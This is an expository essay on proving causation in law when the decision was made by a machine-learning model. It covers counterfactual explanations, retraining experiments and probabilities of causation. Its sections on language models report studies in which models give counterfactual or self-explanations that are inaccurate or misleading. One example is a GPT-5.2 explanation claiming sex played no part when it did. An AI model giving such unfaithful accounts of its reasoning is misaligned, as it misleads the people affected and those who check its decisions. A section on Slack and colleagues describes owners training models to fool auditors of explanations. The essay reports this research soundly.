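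For the five flags, holding other variables at their actual values means leaving the other flags in place, so removing a single flag still makes no difference. The actual causes are the ten sets of three flags, and each flag is only part of a cause. The original version of the definition lets other variables move away from their actual values. If two flags are removed first, a third becomes decisive, so under that version each flag is a cause by itself.

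The two versions agree on the degree of responsibility, a measure that Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced. Under the original version, it is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the one in question. Here *k* is 2, so each flag's responsibility is 1/3. Under the modified version, it is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes the flag, counting any other variables that must be held fixed. This also gives 1/3. If the applicant had only three flags, each would be decisive and score 1. With 20 flags and a threshold of 14, each would score 1/7.

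The figures for the five flags add up to 5/3 and those for the 20 flags to 20/7, so a court couldn't use them as shares to divide compensation between defendants. They also take no account of fault, because a flag's responsibility is the same whether the agency checked it carefully or made it up.

### But-for causes of a classifier's output

Several papers apply these definitions to learned models. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and two colleagues, 2020) defines actual and but-for causes of a classifier's output and gives a small example. A model adds 0.4 for one input and 0.1 for each of two others, and outputs yes if the total is at least 0.5. With all three inputs present, the total is 0.6. The first input is a but-for cause, because without it the total falls to 0.2. Neither of the others is a but-for cause, because removing just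 one leaves a total of 0.5, which is still enough for a yes. But each is an actual cause under the original definition, because it would be needed for a yes if the other were absent.

Read literally, their definition gives the odd result that the refusal based on five flags has no but-for cause. They count a set of inputs as a but-for cause only if it is also an actual cause, and an actual cause may not contain a smaller one. Each flag is already an actual cause by itself, so no set of three qualifies.

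Mothilal and Tan also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how important each input was to a prediction. They allowed only a highly ranked input to change, to see whether its value had been necessary, and then changed everything except that input, to see whether its value had been sufficient. On three datasets about income and credit, the top-ranked inputs were often neither necessary nor sufficient. For a hospital model with more than 200 inputs, the most important inputs were demographic information according to SHAP, the patient's main complaint according to LIME, and information from triage according to a counterfactual method.

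Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, avoid the odd result. They define a but-for cause as any set of inputs whose values can be changed to reverse the output, when changing only some of those inputs cannot. Under this definition, the five flags form ten but-for causes. They prove that all the but-for causes taken together are necessary and sufficient for the output. They also point out that there can be exponentially many, and that picking out a few omits much of what a person would want to know.

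They therefore summarise the causes by giving each input a single number. One such number is the degree of responsibility, which they prove is the only measure with a particular list of five properties. Two other measures, which depend on how many causes an input belongs to, follow from different lists of properties. For the five flags, the degree of responsibility is 1/3, while the other two measures give 3/8 and 1/8. All three correctly summarise the same ten sets, and a court would have no legal reason to prefer one.

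### A bank that checks only men's credit

More recent work also tries to handle pre-emption. Woydt and colleagues observe that counterfactual explanations apply but-for reasoning with nothing held fixed, and so miss both pre-emption and overdetermination. They present an algorithm and prove that it finds every actual cause of an outcome and nothing else. It was practical in tests on random models with up to 15 yes-or-no variables, but the computation required still grows exponentially in the worst case. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, adapt the modified definition to systems that represent a debate as a network of arguments attacking one another. Earlier methods changed the status of one argument and let the rest of the network change in response. Theirs can change several arguments together and hold others fixed, so it can identify an argument that protected the conclusion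 even if a backup would have protected it otherwise.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and the bank rejects her. If she were a man, the bank would check her score and reject her for bad credit, and if her credit were good, it would still reject her because she is a woman. Neither change alone reverses the decision, so neither her sex nor her credit is a but-for cause.

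Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, Alice's sex is a cause of the refusal. She never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we hold that fixed and change only her sex, she gets the loan.

To avoid an exhaustive search, Urbaniak and colleagues give each possible cause a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their program samples combinations of facts to change and facts to hold fixed, and averages how much difference the changes make. They prove that under certain conditions the score is above zero exactly when something is an actual cause. The score agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks on a synthetic model, and the method also worked on models too large for exhaustive search. It ranks Alice's sex above her credit, but only when some facts are held fixed. The method needs an existing causal model, and sampling can miss a cause that shows up only in rare combinations.

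The verdict about Alice also depends on how the bank's process works internally. Imagine a second bank that looks at sex and credit together and lends only to men with good credit. It would give every applicant the same answer as the first bank, so an investigator who can only submit applications and read the answers could not tell the two apart. But the second bank has no separate credit check whose result could be held fixed, so the actual cause of Alice's refusal there is her sex and her credit jointly.

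### Using the definitions in court

That difference shouldn't matter if Alice claims for the lost loan. Both banks would have refused her even if they had treated her like a man, so she can't recover the cost of not getting the money. But if she complains that the first bank refused even to consider her, her sex is a but-for cause of that treatment, because a man would have had his credit checked. A careful description of the harm can therefore give the same result as the more complicated definition.

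Formal definitions can't settle the question that the judges decided in *Burrage* and *Arch*. An expert could prove that each of the three agencies' false flags belongs to six of the ten sets, and Scalia could accept the proof and still say that the refusal did not result from any one of them. Another court could apply the reasoning about the bus in *Arch* and treat each flag as a cause on the same evidence.

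They are more useful for showing that a collection of errors mattered when no single error did. One of the five properties that Biradar and colleagues require concerns merging several inputs into one. If three false flags came from a single mix-up, they can be merged into one input, which has a responsibility of 1 (the sum of the three separate thirds) and is a but-for cause. But the model contains no information about whether the flags came from one mix-up or three, so the claimant has to establish that from the agencies' records.

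The lender could improve on any one of the ten explanations by telling the applicant that any three of the five flags lead to a refusal and that she had all five. She would then know that correcting one or two entries won't help, and a court could work out the effect of any combination of errors. A learned model with hundreds of weighted inputs seldom has a rule that short, so a court would again need to have the model rerun with every correction included.

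## Image and language models: when the closest change explains nothing

A model that takes photographs as input has far more inputs than a credit-scoring model, and the closest change can then be useless as an explanation. Suppose an insurer uses an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, to decide whether photographs of damaged cars support a claim. The classifier rejects a driver's claim for a dented door. A program then finds the smallest change to her photograph that would have got the claim approved. The change alters thousands of colour values by amounts too small to see, so the new photograph looks exactly like the old one.

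This is an adversarial perturbation, so called because an attacker can use it to fool a classifier. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name". The altered photograph fits their definition, but the driver learns nothing from it that would help her contest the refusal.

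They noted that such attacks mostly use distance functions that spread small changes over many inputs, unlike the one they recommend. They also suggested, informally, that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that a counterfactual should describe a possible world, and that this is at least as important as being close to the original. They thought more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactual explanations for data such as photographs.

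The altered photograph would not give a court a relevant alternative to compare with what happened. If an employee had carelessly attached a picture of someone else's car, the court would need the classifier's result for the right picture, and an almost identical copy of the wrong one would not provide it. The copy might still help the driver prove breach, since it may be careless to rely on a classifier that gives different results for photographs nobody can tell apart. To prove causation, she would then have to show what a more careful insurer would have decided.

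### How tiny changes add up

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why this happens. If each of *n* inputs moves by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

*ε* × (|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*w*<sub>n</sub>|) = *ε* × *n* × *m*

where *m* is the average size of the weights. No single input moves by more than *ε*, however many there are, but the total effect grows in proportion to *n*.

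Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and every input is a colour value between 0 and 255. The table compares the effect of moving each value by one level with how much the score ordinarily varies between photographs. For simplicity, it treats the values as independent, with a standard deviation of 50 levels. Random differences partly cancel out, so this variation grows only with the square root of *n*.

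| Number of inputs | Effect of moving each by one level | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 25 |
| 150,528 | 1,505 | 194 |

Changing each input by one level has a negligible effect on the score when there are three inputs, but it moves the score by almost eight standard deviations when there are 150,528, as in a small colour photograph. Real photographs are less random than this calculation assumes, and real classifiers are not linear, but small changes can still add up in the same way.

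A distance function that adds up absolute differences doesn't solve the problem. If the driver's photograph falls 100 points short of approval, changing 10,000 values (only one in fifteen) by one level each would be enough, and so would moving 40 values from one end of the scale to the other. The total change is about 10,000 levels either way, so the two altered photographs are almost equally close to the original. The second would have visible specks of odd colour, but these explain the refusal to pay for a dented door no better than the first set of changes does.

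### Approvals in places where nobody lives

Something similar can happen with ordinary records that have only a few inputs. A model gives an answer for every possible record, even one whose combination of values is unlike anyone's in the training data. Its answer for such a record may be an accident of training. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) studies how often counterfactuals are records of this kind.

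They call a counterfactual justified if a path of small changes connects it to a real training example that the model correctly gives the same result, and the model's result stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual sits in a pocket cut off from any such example. To find the pockets around a person's record, they measured the distance to the nearest correctly classified training example with the opposite result. They generated many artificial records within that distance, ran the model on them, and grouped neighbouring records that had the opposite result. They then widened the area until each group either connected to a real example or stopped growing.

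In a test on reoffending data, using a random forest in which 200 decision trees vote on each case, 81 per cent of the records had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. On average, 27 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. In the other tests, between 29 and 63 per cent of records had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. Some simple models, such as logistic regression, have no isolated pockets.

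Laugel and colleagues also tried three search methods on the records most at risk. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the explanations were justified, depending on the method and the data. On the reoffending data, at least 94 per cent were justified, so the methods mostly avoided the pockets there.

An explanation from an isolated pocket of approvals is a poor guide to how the model treats people in general, because applicants with almost the same record may be refused, but it can still matter in court. If correcting a false debt would have put an applicant's record inside such a pocket, the lender would have given her the loan, even if only by a quirk of the model, and the false debt would be a but-for cause of the refusal. The pocket is irrelevant only if no lawful conduct would have put her there.

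### A model trained to pass an audit

A model's owner can also make the search go wrong deliberately, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. Because the search tends to get stuck in poor solutions, they were able to train neural networks so that a search starting from a real record would find only a distant counterfactual, while one starting from a slightly altered record would find a close one. The owner could then alter the records only of people it wanted to favour. In their example, changing a man's age by half a year produces advice on getting a loan that is much easier to follow.

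An auditor who compared the advice given to the two groups would see nothing wrong. In one experiment, the model used 99 inputs to predict whether an American community had violent crime. With the 2017 search method, the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for predominantly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the secret alteration, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, a factor of about 20. With three other search methods, it fell by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. On German credit data, where the model favoured men, the distance for men roughly halved. In most cases the models were nearly as accurate as one that had not been manipulated, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

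Some defences worked but had drawbacks. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the record before each search, the advantage almost disappeared, but the crime model's accuracy fell from 81 to 75 per cent. Starting from a completely random record, much as the 2017 article recommends, reduced the advantage to a factor of about four. Using fewer inputs in the search also helped. The attack is designed for an owner who knows which search method the auditor will use, so an auditor might do better to keep the method secret.

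A court that relied on such an audit would have no protection against manipulation by the model's builder. Changing only the sex field and rerunning the model, as in the hiring example, won't reveal unequal advice, because the manipulation happens before the search for an explanation. To uncover it, a woman would need the records the lender actually entered into the search for her and for comparable men.

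### Ten methods and one applicant

An owner who can choose between explanation methods can change the explanation without tampering with the model. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) describe a 26-year-old widowed Native American woman whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year. They used ten counterfactual methods to find what would change the prediction. One found no answer. Two changed only her capital gains, to $8,614, while another raised them to $28,533 and her age to 50. Two changed her sex to male. One of the methods designed to give realistic results changed her to a married Black 17-year-old from Hong Kong.

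A bank that used such a model for loans could hide the influence of sex or race by choosing a method whose explanations included neither, just as it could by adjusting the distance function, even though every available explanation would be true. Barocas and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that explanations of this kind give decision makers "unchecked power".

To measure how much choice there is, Brughmans and colleagues applied the ten methods, plus two of other kinds, to 40 datasets and two types of model, producing 192,000 explanations. For each person, they calculated the share of the model's inputs that at least one counterfactual explanation left out. For random forests this share averaged 99.6 per cent, so someone who wanted to keep a particular input out of an explanation could nearly always do so.

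That figure can be high even when the methods work properly. If one method changes only income and another changes only age, every input is missing from at least one explanation, so the score is 100 per cent. The figure measures how much freedom there is in choosing the explanation, and the remedy is to remove that freedom, as the court in Bayreuth did.

Requiring realistic explanations doesn't remove the choice either. Six of the ten methods try to produce records that resemble real data, which should rule out advice such as waiting 200 years for a loan. With only those six available, the average was still 98.6 per cent. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), methods still give widely different results, particularly when they optimise different measures of quality, and there is no single agreed standard for a good explanation.

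Agreeing on one method would not be enough, because its settings also affect the explanation. Some methods even give a different answer each time they run. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) found similar disagreement between ten methods for a single credit applicant. According to Brughmans and colleagues, it also identifies six stages at which someone can influence an explanation, including the choice of training data.

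### When the application is a letter

Language models add further difficulties. A company might give a language model each job applicant's CV and covering letter and ask whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The input is text, and there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two texts are.

One common measure of the closeness of two texts counts the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divides by the number of words in the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. An applicant writes, "I have never managed a team." Deleting "never" reverses the meaning, but the two sentences score 0.83. "Leading staff is something I have yet to do" means much the same as the original and scores only 0.11. Another measure uses a second learned model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists,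 but that model has faults of its own.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) use both measures in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* because they think no single measure is enough. They do not claim to have found the closest possible text, since nobody can check every letter an applicant might have written.

A court doesn't need a distance measure if the claim itself specifies the alternative. If the company attached a stranger's reference to the application, an expert can replace it with the right one. In a sex discrimination claim, the expert can change the name and related details. But if the applicant alleges that the model undervalued her experience, there are many ways to rewrite the letter, and each side can choose a version that suits it.

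### One letter and two answers

Running the model again may not settle the matter, even when both sides agree on the text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same letter, given to the same model, can therefore lead to an invitation on Monday and a rejection on Tuesday. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most probable word, but users cannot choose the setting on some models.

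*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently one model, Llama 3.3 70B, makes the same prediction. The researchers asked it to predict from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000, using 50 wordings of the question and a temperature of 1. The predictions were stable except in a narrow region around the boundary where the answer switches from no to yes, so most people would get the same prediction on a second run. But the closest counterfactual lies just across that boundary, so it is likely to fall in the unstable region.

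Chance also makes the but-for question ambiguous. Suppose the company carelessly attached the wrong reference to a woman's application and the model rejected her. In repeated runs, the model invites her 30 per cent of the time with the wrong reference and 60 per cent of the time with the right one. On this evidence, a careful company would more likely than not have invited her, so her claim seems to pass the but-for test.

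The company could reply that her rejection is evidence about how the random choice turned out. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 100 and invites her if the number is below the percentage. Since it rejected her with the wrong reference, the number must have been above 30. Assuming the draw would have been the same with the right reference, she would have been invited only if the number was between 30 and 60. The probability of that is 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent, so her claim fails.

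Both calculations are correct. The first assumes a new draw and the second keeps the old one, and the but-for test doesn't specify which to use. The second seems closer to the usual legal approach, which corrects the breach and leaves everything else as it was. But if the company would have needed another day to find the right reference, the model would have run at a different time with a different draw. A company that stored the number drawn could avoid the argument about probabilities if the court keeps the old draw. If the number was 45, she would have been invited with the right reference. Without that record, the court has only a percentage and can't reliably determine what would have happened in her case.

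### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

The company could ask the language model itself to explain the decision and forward its reply to the applicant, for example that two more years of experience would have got her an interview. That reply is a counterfactual explanation, but the model may have generated it without searching for a change that would alter the decision or checking that this one would.

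Mayne and colleagues tested such explanations in a 2025 paper co-written by Chris Russell, who also co-wrote the 2017 proposal. They had seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, predict income, house prices and heart disease from two to four inputs. With so few inputs, they could run each model on every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and see exactly where its answer changed. They then asked each model to alter a record so that it would have given the other answer, and ran the model on the altered record in a new conversation.

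When asked for any counterfactual, the models almost always gave a true one. On the income task, 97 per cent of the altered records changed the prediction. But the changes were far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house the task allowed in 46 per cent of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. It is obvious without a model that such a house would be expensive. Across all the models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of the answers were the closest counterfactual.

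When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of true explanations fell to 36 per cent. The models found the closest counterfactual more often than before, but only 15 per cent of the time.

Little of this is due to chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of the false explanations remained false under all 50 wordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle for the stronger models either. Given four records, o3 always picked the one closest to the original. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, and in none of them did the model try to predict its own answer to the altered record. Explicit instructions to make that prediction raised the share of true explanations only from 21 to 23 per cent.

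Kalyvas and colleagues had ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families classify short texts, such as film reviews, and then edit the texts so that their own answers would change. Each doubling in a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing made the edits smaller and closer to what human readers considered important, but the edits changed the models' answers less often. A judge who chose the more sensible-looking explanation could therefore choose the less accurate one.

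### Newer models

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Each model explained an answer in its own way, rather than being asked for a counterfactual. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and the two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details.

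They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, the gain is 10 out of a possible 30 points, or 33 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped somewhat. Mayne and colleagues report that *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which also tested human readers, had positive results too.

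Most of that help did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation by another company's model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. A court should therefore not treat a model as a witness with special access to its own reasons, since an outside expert who saw the same answer could often explain it almost as well.

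Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. The figure was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

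In that example, a lawyer who accepted the explanation would conclude that sex had played no part, but changing the sex of the people involved shows that it did. This was not the usual pattern. In the income task, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes to sex or race did not. Even so, a rejected applicant who is given a misleading explanation may drop a good claim or spend money on a hopeless one.

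She can at least have the explanation tested. If the company has kept the model, its instructions, its settings and her application, an expert can add two years of experience to the application and run the model many times to see whether an invitation would have been likely.

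## Retraining the model without the alleged fault

Running a stored model again can test whether an alleged mistake caused a decision only if the mistake is in the model's input. Suppose a developer trained a lender's credit model on old files in which clerks had recorded many repaid loans as defaults, mostly for borrowers who had recently moved house. The model refuses an applicant who has just moved. Her own record is correct, so changing it won't show what the lender would have decided if the developer had corrected the files before training.

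An explanation that a loan applicant would have been approved with an income of £45,000 doesn't show whether bad training files caused her refusal, because it describes only the deployed model. A model trained on corrected files might approve people like her from £28,000, which is below her income, in which case the bad files caused the refusal. Or it might require £32,000, which is above her income, and the lender would have refused her anyway.

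The replacement model depends on the allegation. A claimant might allege that the developer chose the wrong objective, for example by training the model to predict which borrowers would pay the most interest instead of which would repay. The replacement then has to be trained on different labels, in this case whether each borrower repaid. If she alleges that the developer left out a test, she also has to show that the test would have revealed the model's defect and what the developer would have done about it, because a test doesn't change a model by itself.

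### Training it again, many times

The most direct test is to repeat the training with and without the alleged fault. An expert takes the original data, code and settings, trains perhaps 500 models on the faulty files and 500 on corrected ones, and enters the applicant's real record into all 1,000.

One model of each kind would not be enough, because training involves chance. The program usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured the effect of chance on small neural networks trained on four datasets. Changing only the seed altered 4.57 per cent of a network's predictions on average. Deleting between 1 and 10 per cent of the training examples, with the same seed, altered only 1.87 per cent. An expert who removed some bad files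 and retrained once with a new seed could easily mistake the effect of the seed for the effect of removing the files.

Models of that size are inexpensive to retrain. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran their whole study, with 4,000 altered networks, on a laptop. But a single training run for a large language model can cost far more than any one claim is worth.

The developer may also have lost the code or deleted the old files, as data protection law sometimes requires. An expert could still train models on similar data, but the developer would object that they were different models.

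Even if everything survives, the parties may disagree about whether a careful developer would have corrected the wrong entries, deleted every doubtful file, or started again with newer files. As with the speeding driver, a court should presumably compare the actual developer with one that took only the care the law required. But there is no rule as precise as a speed limit for how many wrong entries training data may contain.

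### Equally good models that disagree

Many models can fit the same data about equally well and still differ. Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Researchers now call the resulting disagreement about individual people predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Marx and colleagues.

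The random seed alone can change a model's medical diagnosis. For the main experiments in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 models on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the best model in their group. Yet models in the same group gave different predictions for some images. The share of such images ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one type of model on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasound scans.

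More accurate models tend to disagree less because they make fewer errors. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network for the ultrasound scans, average accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and disagreement stayed about the same.

Frohnapfel and colleagues measure disagreement about one person by the conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common answer. If 40 per cent of the models refuse an applicant, her conflict ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. On COMPAS, an American dataset on reoffending, they trained 500 simple decision trees and found at least some conflict for 48 per cent of people. When they considered all the comparably accurate trees, more than two million, the figure rose only to 52 per cent. A few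 hundred models can therefore be enough, provided the expert varies the training data as well as the seed and settings. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers of high-risk systems give users a way to check the conflict for each person. If a lender kept those figures, they would be useful evidence in a later claim.

These studies select models somewhat differently from the way a court needs. In an experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) considers all the models that the same process could have produced from different samples of data, regardless of their accuracy. That is closer to the but-for test, which depends on what a careful process would have produced. If the developer normally trains ten models and keeps the best, the expert should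 do the same with the corrected files.

### Explanations that stop being true

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that early research found counterfactual explanations fragile when randomised training could produce different models. Kostrzewa and Zięba recently tested the 2017 search method by generating explanations for their original networks, altering the networks in eight ways, including new seeds, data and designs, and checking whether each explanation still held. On average, 68 per cent of explanations held for breast cancer data, 60 per cent for wine quality and 59 per cent for diabetes. The figure for home equity loans was 52 per cent, so a borrower who followed the advice exactly would have had little better than an even chance of success with an altered model.

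Some newer methods look for explanations that survive such changes. Explanations from one of them, RobX, held in at least 99.4 per cent of cases for every dataset and type of change, but on the loan data they required people to change their records more than twice as much as the 2017 method did. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) found in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that robust explanations also push people towards the way the majority behaves, an effect that is worst for under-represented groups. They suggest that the model's owner should share the burden. When updating the model, the owner can choose from several equally good candidates one that keeps its earlier advice valid.

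A robust explanation gives the applicant better advice, but it doesn't help with her claim against the developer. Every retrained model might approve her at £55,000, but for the claim she needs to know what those models would do at her actual £30,000.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training-data attribution estimates how a model would have behaved without certain training examples. The obvious method is to retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this takes too much computation for large datasets.

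A common shortcut gives each example a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it is not. The program calculates how quickly the model's output would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the example's influence, and the estimate is

output without the examples ≈ actual output − sum of their influences

Suppose the applicant's score is 66 and she needs 70 to get the loan. If there are 30 wrong files and each has an influence of −0.2 on her score, her estimated score without them is 66 + 6 = 72, so she would get the loan.

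Adding up the influences of individual examples ignores interactions between them. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also points out this weakness in methods that score each example separately. If 30 files repeat the same mistake, removing one may change almost nothing because the other 29 remain. Each file then has a tiny influence, and the sum can greatly understate the effect of removing all 30. This is the same overdetermination problem as with the warning flags.

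For large neural networks, even the influences used to be rough approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate them exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. They repeatedly removed a different random 1 per cent of the training examples, retrained the model, and compared the results with their estimates. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the results in exactly the right order, was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned small language model, Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model.

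MAGIC was less accurate in tests that removed as much as 20 per cent of the data. The tests also removed examples at random, whereas the wrong files in a lawsuit will probably have something in common. The method needs a training procedure in which small changes to the weights have smooth effects. Many standard procedures don't meet this condition, so an expert might have to analyse a modified version of the developer's procedure.

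Ilyas and Engstrom say that running MAGIC for one prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. If the parties agree on which files were bad, retraining the model once without them therefore takes less computation. MAGIC is more useful when they disagree, because after one calculation an expert can estimate the effect of removing any small group of files that either side proposes. It can't replace retraining if the complaint is about the training objective.

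### From 40 and 15 per cent to a probability

Suppose the expert can retrain the model, and that 200 of the 500 models trained on the faulty files (40 per cent) refuse the applicant, compared with 75 of the 500 trained on corrected files (15 per cent). The deployed model refused her. The court wants to know how likely it is that she would not have been refused if the files had been correct.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur:

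PN = P(approval without the fault | fault and refusal)

Imagine 100 equally likely ways for the chance events in training to turn out. With the fault, the model refuses her in 40 of them, and without it, in 15. If all of those 15 are among the 40, then 25 of the 40 refusals depend on the fault:

PN = (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.40 = 0.625

If none of the 15 are among the 40, all 40 refusals depend on the fault, and PN is 1. The overlap is at most 15, so PN is at least 0.625.

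This lower bound requires what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, or no confounding, which here means that the chance events don't depend on whether the files are faulty. The expert can ensure this in the experiment by assigning seeds without regard to the files. But the deployed model must also be a typical product of the process. If the developer tried ten seeds and kept the strictest model, 40 per cent is the wrong starting figure.

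PN is exactly 0.625 only under a second assumption, monotonicity, which means that removing the fault never turns an approval into a refusal, whatever the chance events. The assumption is often plausible for a poison, which seldom protects anyone from the disease it causes. It is doubtful for a learned model, because correcting some files changes many weights at once and could lower a particular applicant's score.

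In a civil court, the applicant doesn't need the second assumption, because even the lower bound is above one half. In a criminal trial, for instance over a medical model that had missed a fatal illness, a jury could not be sure of causation on these figures. The prosecution couldn't rely on the possibility that PN is 1, because the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. To raise the lower bound to 99 per cent, the corrected models would have to fail in only 0.4 per cent of runs instead of 15.

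Training more models also makes the estimate more precise. With 500 of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower bound, which allows for chance in the choice of seeds, runs from about 53 to 70 per cent. With 200 of each kind and the same proportions, it would run from 46 to 74 per cent, and the developer could point out that the true figure might be below 50 per cent.

A court might prefer a simpler calculation that ignores the evidence that the deployed model refused her, just as a new draw ignored the evidence in the example of the job applicant with the wrong reference. On this calculation, 85 per cent of the careful models approve her, so a careful developer's model probably would have done so. Both calculations favour the applicant here. But if 25 per cent of the careful models refused her, the simpler calculation would give her a 75 per cent chance of approval, while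 the lower bound on PN would be only 37.5 per cent.

The outcome of the case can also depend on what careful conduct would have required of the developer. The table gives invented results for three things the developer might have done, assuming that 40 per cent of the models trained on the faulty files refuse her.

| Careful conduct | Careful models that refuse her | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|
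| Correct the wrong entries | 15% | 62.5% |
| Delete every doubtful file | 22% | 45% |
| Start again with newer files | 8% | 80% |

If the complaint is that the developer left out a test, the bound must be multiplied by the chance that the test would have revealed the fault. If that chance is 70 per cent, and the developer would have corrected the entries after finding the fault, the bound falls from 62.5 per cent to about 44 per cent.

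### A twin with the same seed

These percentages describe many possible models, but the lender used only one. If the developer kept the random seed, an expert could train a second model on the corrected files, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, and see whether it approves the applicant.

An example in a tutorial from MPI-SWS, a German research institute, shows why keeping the chance events the same can matter. A treatment saves the sight of 99 per cent of patients but blinds the 1 per cent who have a rare condition. Without it, the 99 per cent go blind and the 1 per cent don't. A doctor treats a patient, who goes blind. His blindness shows that he has the rare condition, so without the treatment he would have kept his sight. Someone who knew only that 99 per cent of untreated patients go blind might conclude that the treatment made no difference. The seed is like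 the rare condition because it was already settled when the developer used the faulty files, and the but-for test normally leaves such facts as they were.

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that definitions of harm that compare these two outcomes depend on something nobody can confirm or rule out. That objection is much weaker for a model, because an expert can train one version with the alleged fault and another without it.

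This also lets the expert estimate PN instead of only bounding it, even if the original seed is lost. The expert uses the same 500 seeds for both sets of files. Suppose the faulty files lead to a refusal with 200 of the seeds, and with those same 200 seeds the corrected files lead to 150 approvals and 50 refusals. The estimate of PN is then 150/200, or 75 per cent. The corrected files lead to another 25 refusals with seeds for which the faulty files led to an approval, so monotonicity is false in this case.

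However, a shared seed doesn't always keep the chance events the same. If the expert deletes some files, the program shuffles a shorter list, and the same seed can put the remaining files in a different order. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by leaving the deleted examples in place with a weight of 0, but a real developer probably wouldn't have done that. Cleaning up the files might also have taken weeks and led to other changes. It would also be odd for an applicant's claim to fail because the expert used seed 41, if she would have got the loan with seed 40 or 42.

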